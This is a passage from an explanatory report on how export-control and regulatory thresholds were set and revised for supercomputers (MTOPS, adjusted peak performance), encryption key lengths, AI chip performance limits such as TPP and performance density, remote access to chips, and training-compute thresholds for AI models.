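The benefit of using a cluster depended on the problem. Goodman and colleagues had found that clusters worked very well when each computer could do its share independently, as in some image analysis, but poorly for weather prediction, where the computers constantly have to exchange results over a slow network. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that operating a cluster was harder than building one. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis also concluded that clusters did not match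 a single high-performance computer. The limits therefore still denied buyers convenience and speed on certain problems, more than they denied them raw computing power.

MTOPS also ranked complete machines badly. The most specialized supercomputers were vector machines, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. They performed much better on some military problems than ordinary processors with the same theoretical speed, but the CTP formula largely left out this difference. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had gained for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), this overstated those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. If officials kept raising the limit to release ordinary machines, they would eventually release the vector machines as well.

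### Adjusted peak performance

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments reviewed their own computing needs and ran benchmark tests to find a class of machines that governments could still control and a metric that would identify it. The United States and Japan proposed the result to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members agreed to it that December.

The new metric, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision typical of scientific simulation. Its formula is

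APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ, where *R*ᵢ = FPOᵢ × *F*ᵢ.

- *n* is the number of processors in the computer, and *i* identifies one of them.
- FPOᵢ is the largest number of these operations that processor *i* can perform in one cycle of its clock.
- *F*ᵢ is the processor's frequency, in cycles per second.
- *R*ᵢ is the resulting peak rate, in operations per second.
- *W*ᵢ is a weight for the type of processor: 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.

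Dividing the result by a trillion gives the number of weighted teraflops (WT). A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers adds nothing to the total, however fast it is. AI chips do much of their work on shorter numbers, so APP understates their usefulness for AI.

One of the bureau's examples was a machine with a single chip, an Itanium with two cores running at 4 billion cycles a second. The bureau gave its APP as 0.0384 WT, which implies 16 operations per core in each cycle. The two cores then perform 2 × 16 × 4 billion = 128 billion operations a second, or 0.128 teraflops. The Itanium is not a vector processor, so its weight is 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.0384 WT. A machine would need at least 20 of these chips, with a combined APP of 0.768 WT, to exceed the limit of 0.75 WT.

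Because of the weights, an ordinary computer reached the limit at 2.5 teraflops and a vector machine at about 0.83. The bureau called the lower weight a "rough approximation" of how the two types had compared over a representative range of applications. The weights were thus an average from the machines of one period, and changes in computer design could make them outdated even if officials kept raising the limit.

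APP did not solve the problem of clusters, because the formula leaves out processors joined only by a local network. The bureau chose a threshold of 0.75 WT partly because China had already built clusters that were among the world's 500 fastest computers. Governments had stopped trying to limit how much computing power a country could assemble and now tried to control a narrower class of machines, with vector processors or specially designed connections, that only a few companies could build.

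This was closer to the Stanford test than the increases of 2000 to 2002 had been. The bureau said it had considered two factors that bear on *L*, what Tier 3 countries could achieve and which machines governments could control, and one that bears on *U*, the computers that American defense agencies bought and used. It still relied on industry forecasts to set a related limit on the technology and software for making computers. That limit was 0.04 WT, just above the rating of the Itanium chip that manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007.

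The immediate effect on trade was small. The bureau expected license applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 percent over the next six months, but this meant only about six fewer applications.

### Replacing a metric and raising a value

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS took effect two months after it was announced, but replacing MTOPS took about seven years. Experts began suggesting alternatives in 1999. Some proposed simply counting processors, and others wanted to include memory or the speed of connections inside the machine. These ideas either led to disputes over definitions or required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data. By 2000 American officials and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was outdated, but they had no replacement that was both better and easy to calculate.

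The law was another obstacle. The 1998 act named composite theoretical performance, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing or eliminating MTOPS would require a change in the statute. In the end, the President reported the new limit to Congress in February 2006 under the procedure for changing the old one.

The bureau then had to convert the other limits in its rules that used MTOPS. For many of the smaller ones, it found a processor whose old rating was close to the limit, calculated that processor's APP and rounded up. The two metrics correspond so loosely that one limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while another of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT. For the main limit, the bureau made sure that every computer at or below 190,000 MTOPS was also below 0.75 WT. Some computers rated above 190,000 MTOPS also fell below the new limit, so the change of metric relaxed the rule.

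Each time officials raised the main limit, they overlooked an exemption for computers of up to 500 MTOPS in a rule on notifying Congress about sales to states that supported terrorism. Eventually no computer that slow was subject to national security controls, and the bureau removed the exemption in 2006. It kept another very low limit, of 6 MTOPS, for exports to the same states and converted it to 0.00001 WT, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s. Outdated limits can easily persist when the aim is to restrict nearly all trade with a country, because officials have no reason to exempt ordinary products.

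### The increase agreed in December 2009

The limit still had to be raised after the metric improved. In December 2009 the Wassenaar members agreed to double it from 0.75 to 1.5 WT. The President did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, and because of the 60-day wait, the United States could not apply the new limit before April. Members without such a law could adopt it as soon as they had amended their own lists, and their companies could then sell computers for which American companies still needed a license.

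The 60 days accounted for only a small part of this delay. When the members adopted APP in December 2005, the President reported to Congress within two months and the new rule took effect in April. The administration had finished reviewing military needs before it proposed the change, so it probably had most of the justification ready. In 2009 the agreement came first and the report followed slowly. A reporting requirement can therefore delay a small technical update longer than a major reform if officials prepare the evidence in advance only for the reform.

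The members have since raised the limit to 70 WT, more than 90 times its 2005 value. An ordinary computer reaches the new limit at about 233 teraflops.

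## Key-length limits for exported encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which is a number, can read it. Since December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list has covered encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits. Phones, laptops and web browsers now routinely use keys of 128 bits or more, yet companies can sell most of them abroad without a license because the Arrangement's members exempted nearly all ordinary products from the limit. The members never raised the 56-bit limit itself, although they had raised the speed limit for computers.

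### What key length measures

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. If the cipher (the method of scrambling) has no other weakness, an attacker has to try one key after another. Each added bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the work. Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and going from 56 to 64 multiplies it by another 256.

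| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all on one fast computer of 1992 | Time on a special machine of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 year | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 66,000 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 17 million years | 6.5 years |

The 1992 column is based on an estimate from that time that a computer performing 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break a 40-bit key. The last column is based on a machine that tries 90 billion keys a second. Both are calculated on the assumption that testing a key takes the same effort at every length. On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search.

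If computers double in speed every 18 months, a regulator can keep the time needed for an attack constant by raising the limit one bit every 18 months, but no government adopted such a rule. Encrypting a message with a 128-bit key takes the user's computer only slightly more work than with a 56-bit key.

### Forty bits

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, long used regulations defining cryptography as a weapon to block nearly all exports of encryption, including some antivirus programs, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). American allies dropped their own bans after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to allow exports of any commercially available encryption program. The Bush administration then reached a compromise with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on July 17, 1992. It agreed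 to permit exports of mass-market software that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of up to 40 bits.

The journalist Simson Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* that 40 bits was the longest key the NSA would accept. Officials refused to let companies export mass-market software that used the government's own Data Encryption Standard, which had 56-bit keys. Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, inferred that the agency either wanted encryption to be difficult or expensive to use, or knew how to break what it had approved. An executive at the computer maker NeXT calculated that a few hundred of his company's workstations could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in a day. The NSA could presumably do so much faster, so the limit probably reflected what the agency could read.

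John Gilmore, a programmer and co-founder of the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, had seen a draft of the deal. In a mailing-list post, *Re: PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement* (Gilmore, 1992), he objected that public cryptographers had never examined the two ciphers and that weak exportable products would give users "the illusion of security." He urged programmers to write strong email encryption in a country that did not restrict it.

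The 1992 agreement let industry representatives meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser limits, but the general 40-bit limit lasted until the end of 1996. Representative Maria Cantwell tried to relax the controls through legislation in 1993. The House Intelligence Committee deleted the measure after the NSA lobbied heavily against it, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. In mid-1995 two independent groups broke 40-bit keys from the export version of Netscape's web browser, according to the book chapter *Encryption and U.S. Law*. Each effort took many computers and several days.

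### Fifty-six bits, with conditions

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, finished a two-year study for Congress. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, describes a conflict between the government's need to intercept foreign communications and American businesses' need to protect their information. The committee recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit DES easily because it met "most general commercial requirements," as quoted in *New US national crypto policy study released*. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also wanted officials to raise the limit periodically as technology advanced.

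The Business Software Alliance, which represented the largest software companies, called 56 bits the minimum that would keep them competitive abroad, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996). Officials objected that longer keys would hamper their work. Companies wanted keys long enough to keep out criminals and competitors, but the government wanted its own agencies to be able to break them.

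The Clinton administration tried to avoid this conflict through key recovery, a design that lets someone other than the user obtain the key, so that officials with legal authority can read the message. Under a rule that took effect on December 30, 1996, companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if they committed to building or marketing products that had it. They could export products with key recovery, using keys of any length, after a single review.

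The administration was using the 56-bit allowance to promote key recovery. Officials did not worry about a long key if they could obtain a copy of it, so key length alone was a poor measure of the intelligence loss they feared. The National Research Council's committee had advised against promoting key recovery aggressively at that stage.

### A 56-bit key found in 56 hours

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed how weak 56-bit keys had become. A team led by Gilmore and the cryptographer Paul Kocher spent less than $250,000, including design work, on a machine that only tested DES keys. It tried about 90 billion keys a second and took 56 hours to find the key to a message in a public contest, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys.

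A criminal organization or a foreign company could afford such a machine, so businesses could no longer rely on DES to protect valuable secrets. But the demonstration made 56-bit exports easier for the government to accept, since the NSA had far more money and could surely build faster machines. In September the administration announced it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. After a one-time technical review, companies could export them to any country except the seven the United States listed as supporters of terrorism, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

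### The Wassenaar decision of December 1998

Before December 1998, the Wassenaar list exempted mass-market encryption software regardless of key length. Stricter US rules put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in other member countries. The United States spent two years trying to change the list.

On December 3, 1998, the 33 members agreed to release all products with keys of 56 bits or less from controls and to control mass-market products above 64 bits. Mass-market hardware below 64 bits would now be treated as leniently as software already was. USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) reproduces a Commerce Department statement that the new limit closed "a significant loophole" and let governments review strong products that might otherwise reach "rogue end users." The statement gives no reason for choosing 64 bits. The 56-bit limit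 matches the key length of DES and was already American policy, but the members adopted it less than five months after Gilmore's team found a DES key.

The US and German governments described the Wassenaar agreement differently, but both accounts were accurate. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, presented the 64-bit limit as the most important result in *Reinsch On Crypto/Wassenaar* (1998). The German government announced that the members had relaxed the controls and kept key recovery out of the agreement, in a statement reproduced in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998). The members had relaxed the rules for short keys and also given themselves new authority over strong encryption software sold to the public.

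The second change mattered more to people who wanted strong encryption. The Internet Architecture Board's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) records that the board and a companion group, which oversee the internet's technical standards, "deplore" the new limits on encryption software. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign (GILC), a coalition of civil-liberties groups, told the Wassenaar secretariat that any decision should start from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. GILC objected to any key-length limit because it held that people have a right to communicate privately.

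### The end of the mass-market limit

The 64-bit limit lasted two years. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that, with some exceptions, companies could export encryption with keys of any length and without key recovery. It issued the rules in January 2000. Industry appeared satisfied, but privacy groups still worried about government surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

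In fiscal year 1999, American officials approved 1,517 license applications for encryption products, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied 20, worth about $13 million. They returned another 212 without action. These figures understate the effect of the controls, since companies had little reason to apply if they expected a refusal, and some designed weaker versions for export. But the figures suggest that by then the system was mostly delaying sales and informing the government about products.

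The Wassenaar members removed the 64-bit limit for mass-market products at the end of 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the American list to match in June 2002. American rules still required an additional procedure for mass-market products above 64 bits before a company could use the exemption. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption but found little support.

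### What the 56-bit limit still covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) still applies to products that use a "symmetric" cipher, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message, if the key is "in excess of 56 bits." The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) and the American guidance in BIS's *Key Length* give the same figure.

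The list has separate limits for asymmetric ciphers, which use two mathematically related keys. An attacker can break these by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every key, so their key lengths are not comparable with those of symmetric ciphers. The limit is 512 bits for ciphers that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and 112 bits for those based on elliptic curves. The members set no minimum length for several newer types designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

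An exporter whose product exceeds 56 bits then has to check a series of exemptions:

- **Purpose.** The main encryption entry covers only encryption that keeps data confidential. It leaves out digital signatures, checks of a user's identity and copy protection for films, among other uses.
- **Mass-market sale.** The Cryptography Note exempts products that anyone can buy from stock without restriction, if users can install them without much help and cannot easily change the encryption. The product must interest a wide range of people or businesses, and buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. Authorities may ask for technical details to check these conditions.
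- **Type of product.** Further notes exempt many smart cards, civilian phones, servers and industrial sensors, subject to conditions.
- **Personal use.** A traveler may take an encrypted device abroad for his or her own use.

The Wassenaar Arrangement also exempts software in the public domain, which it defines as software that anyone may pass on without restriction. This exemption covers many free encryption programs.

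A company selling a popular phone doesn't need an export license, even if the phone uses a 256-bit key. A company that builds a custom encrypted network for a foreign ministry may need one, even with the same cipher and key length. Key length no longer separates the two cases, because both keys are far above the 56-bit limit. Officials instead consider how the company sells the product and whether it tailors the product to the buyer.

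Governments continue to adjust the exemptions and add controls. An exemption for small mobile-phone base stations covered equipment serving up to 16 users at once in the 2022 Wassenaar list, and up to 32 in the British list of December 2025. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), the European Union's update of November 20, 2026 put "certain libraries" (code that programmers reuse in their own products) under its information security controls.

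### Why raising the number would not have helped

Foreign buyers never depended on American companies for strong encryption as much as they depended on a few manufacturers for the fastest computers. A fast computer has to leave a factory, but anyone with a copy of an encryption program can make another at almost no cost. PGP, a free email encryption program with 128-bit keys, was available around the world in the 1990s. In 1994 American officials ruled that a company could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, which a foreign programmer could type in, but that the same programs on a diskette were a defense article and required a license.

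Export controls could still affect ordinary users, who mostly accept whatever encryption comes with their software. Netscape's export browser used 40-bit keys because of the American limit, and few of its users would have installed something stronger. The NSA probably kept access to some traffic this way for several years. But the people it had most reason to watch were also the most likely to look for better encryption, and banks and businesses that obeyed the rules got weaker protection against thieves.

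A limit of 64 or 80 bits today would cover almost the same products as 56, since modern ciphers generally start at 128. A limit above 256 bits would exempt nearly all symmetric encryption, including the custom systems that officials still want to review. No limit in between would separate keys that an intelligence agency can find by trial and error from keys it can't, because the 1998 machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key. The members had little to gain from a new number, and the old one still gives them legal authority over products they have not exempted.

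## Performance limits for exported AI chips

In October 2022 the United States limited the performance of AI chips that companies could sell to China without a license. Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, offered a chip just under the limits within weeks. The government changed the metric a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to comply.

### The two limits of October 2022

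The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for any chip that reached both a processing performance of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Exporters calculated processing performance by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. The transfer rate counted all the data the chip could send to and receive from other chips, except volatile memory.

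BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the number of bits gives 4,800 in both cases. This metric counts operations on the short numbers that AI programs use, unlike adjusted peak performance, the metric for whole computers. The transfer rate matters because developers train a large model on many chips, which constantly have to exchange results.

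Officials said that China was using advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. The United States had previously tried to stay a certain distance ahead of its rivals, but it would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Kendler 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Officials therefore did not need to find the least computing power that a particular weapon requires, as the Stanford researchers had tried to do in the 1990s. Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, said that the limits covered only the most advanced chips then in existence.

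The values closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. Officials probably started from the A100 and rounded down.

### Chips made to fit under the limits

The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid them by reducing one value. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The next spring it did the same to its newer, faster H100 and called the result the H800.

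Slower links add fairly little time to a job. Suppose a group of A100s spends 80 hours calculating and 20 hours exchanging data. A800s would need 30 hours for the exchange, so the job would take 110 hours instead of 100. H800s calculate about three times as fast, so they would finish in roughly 55 hours. A Chinese company could therefore buy H800s without a license and finish this job sooner than with A100s, which it could not buy.

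Programmers can further reduce the time chips spend waiting for data by having them calculate while they exchange it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

### Performance density

BIS revised the rule in October 2023 because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." It removed the transfer rate from the test, as National Law Review reported, and kept the value of 4,800, so a chip at that level needed a license however slow its links were.

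BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also tidied up the metric. Companies had complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry, so two firms could rate the same chip differently. The new version, total processing performance (TPP), counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length).

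The 2 follows the industry's custom of counting each step as two operations.

A limit on TPP alone would have left another workaround. A company could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and the buyer could reconnect them. BIS therefore added a second metric, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the area of circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Dividing a chip into four reduces the TPP of each piece but doesn't change its density.

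Under the 2022 formula, the A800's processing performance was 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit, but it needed no license because its transfer rate was well below 600. Under the 2023 formula, its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, which is enough by itself to require a license. Its area is 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04, also above the new limit of 5.92.

Dividing a TPP of 4,800 by 811 square millimeters, about the size of Nvidia's largest chips, gives the density limit of 5.92. The density limit thus seems to extend the old performance limit to smaller chips made with similar technology.

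For data-center chips going to China, the 2023 rule has these levels:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Chips that a company neither designs nor markets for data centers are exempt below 4,800 and require only notice above it. BIS meant this exemption for gaming chips, but Nvidia's best gaming chip, the RTX 4090, slightly exceeded the limit. About two months after BIS issued the rule, Nvidia released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, rated just below 4,800.

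### The H20 and the missing metric

Nvidia designed the H20 for data centers. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so it requires neither a license nor notice. Nvidia had to use a full-sized chip of 814 square millimeters and disable most of its calculating power to keep the density that low. The H20 takes up as much silicon as an H100 but has about 15 percent of its TPP. The density limit worked in this respect, because it made compliant chips expensive to produce for their performance.

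| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (GB per second) | Density | License for China under the 2022 rule | License for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

But the rule no longer limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and it had never limited how fast a chip could read its own memory. Nvidia gave the H20 the same chip-to-chip link speed as the H100, and faster memory. A chip running a trained model has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, so its speed often depends more on memory than on calculation. The H20 was therefore good at running large models, though poor at training them, and running models became a larger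 part of AI work as more people used them.

The government restricted the H20 without changing its published limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a license to export the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link speeds. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. That summer the Trump administration reversed itself and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December the president announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory.

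In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this policy into the regulations. Officials now review license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is just above that of the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. Officials had set the computer limit of 2000 in the same way, slightly above the performance of a particular machine.

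The limit of 4,800 remains in force, so an exporter still needs a license for an H200, but officials no longer presume that they will refuse it. They attached other conditions instead. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), a company may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The cap on shipments addresses a weakness of any limit on single chips, since a buyer can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them.

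### Control by a few governments

BIS at first hoped to make the chip limits multilateral. In 2022 it called them unilateral but promised to adopt multilateral controls if an export control regime agreed on any. In 2023 it wrote that it would submit the entries to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and it numbered them in the series used for multilateral controls.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement were unlikely to agree on limits for AI chips, because Russia can block any addition to the group's control list. Russia had invaded Ukraine eight months before the first chip rule and was a target of Western chip restrictions. The United States also wanted to restrict China in particular, but the arrangement is not aimed at any named country. Even a unanimous decision would not have bound Taiwan, which is not a member but is home to TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

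The United States could act alone because so few companies were involved. American firms designed nearly all the leading AI chips, and TSMC made them with American software and equipment. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS applied such a rule to chips above the limits, including Chinese-designed ones.

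The United States needed allies to restrict chipmaking machines, since Dutch and Japanese companies supply some of the most important ones. In early 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, and both countries then adopted national controls. The three governments could act quickly, and neither Russia nor any other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement could block them.

Speed was the main advantage. BIS replaced the chip metric after one year, whereas the Wassenaar members took about seven years to replace MTOPS. BIS also skipped the usual comment period before the first rule took effect. Companies objected that they had no time to prepare, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to act quickly when tightening a limit, but not when relaxing one.

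A small group also has less protection against foreign competitors. Kendler acknowledged that multilateral controls are more effective than unilateral ones. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that foreign manufacturers would remove American technology from their products to escape American jurisdiction. BIS declined to narrow the rule but promised to watch for this.

### The dispute over the limits

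Supporters say the limits deny China something it needs and cannot yet make. BIS wrote that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies did not produce themselves. The Stanford test's lower bound rests on the same argument, which will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

Critics who commented on the 2022 rule cited research showing that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips, which the limits don't affect. BIS conceded that this may be true of some weapons but said designers of hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons depend on advanced chips. Others predicted the rule would help Chinese suppliers, and BIS accepted that it might. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said they had spurred Chinese competitors and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent.

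Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, and China was already subsidizing its chip industry before 2022. But when a supplier loses half of a large market, local firms gain customers and revenue that they would otherwise have had to win. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the limits than critics often suggest, because the company trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rule failed to cover. This shows that the transfer-rate test was badly chosen, but it doesn't show that every limit would have failed.

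The industry objected most strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, expanded the chip controls and added one on the weights, or learned parameters, of certain advanced AI models. Most of the world would have needed licenses or exceptions for advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade association, called the rule "poorly calibrated, uninformed by accurate data" and complained that officials had not formally consulted companies (SIA, 2025). In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

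### Limits on remote use

All these rules applied to shipping chips or transferring them to a new owner. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A comment on the 2022 rule pointed this out, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. From November 2023, BIS required a license for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could avoid the requirement by renting from a data center that someone else owned.

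A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers such rentals. Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

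The threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting a similar cluster abroad would now require a license. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power without a license to run many models or train a modest one.

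The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single customer in many countries without a license, because the administration considered that amount low risk, according to the law firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That limit covered chips sold to any eligible buyer, whereas the newer figure covers computing power rented to companies from a few countries. Even so, officials now consider less than half of the earlier amount significant when the user is Chinese.

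Data center operators may adapt to the new number as Nvidia did to the old ones. The threshold applies to a single site or to "linked" sites that share work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could also rent a little less than 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centers. It could run a model at all of them but would have difficulty training one across them, because the connections between sites are slow.

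BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls." Officials will decide applications case by case. They consider the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies less dangerous and exempted them. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Chips for American companies in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

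The way the government wrote the rule has drawn criticism. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS has the technical staff for export controls. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had earlier reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of combining sites to be important issues.

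The new rule is harder to apply than a limit on chip performance. A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP, but only the data center's operator knows who is using the chip, how much they use it and for what, and even the operator may not know who ultimately owns a customer. BIS also has less power over chips that have already left the country. Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule have 90 days to obtain a license, and those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." That threat will matter most to operators that still need to buy American chips.

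## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Chip limits affect how much computing power a company can buy. Other rules place duties on developers whose AI models are trained with more than a set amount of compute. An American executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act set it at 10²⁵. California and New York later adopted 10²⁶. At the end of 2023, about four known models exceeded the European threshold and none exceeded the American one. The largest models have since exceeded both.

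### Why regulators count operations

A developer trains a language model by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the amount of computation used in training and how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models that predict better also tend to be better at other tasks, including some that would help a hacker or a weapon builder.

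The metric also has practical advantages, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

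Some early supporters expected these advantages to fade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended using compute to regulate the most advanced models, but warned that progress in hardware and software would gradually make this approach less effective.

### What each threshold triggers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Companies had to tell the government when they were developing or planning such a model and report how they protected its weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

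The general threshold was meant for future models. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model that reached it as of July 2024. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a Hyperdimensional commentary, calls the order "a plausible first draft" because its basic aim was to get a few leading companies to talk to the government about their plans. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

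The EU chose a figure that the leading models had already passed. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission explains that the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing.

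The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can contest it by showing what the model can and cannot do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that has an equivalent impact. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its guidelines also use 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, which brings lighter duties. At least 201 models had exceeded that lower figure by mid-2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

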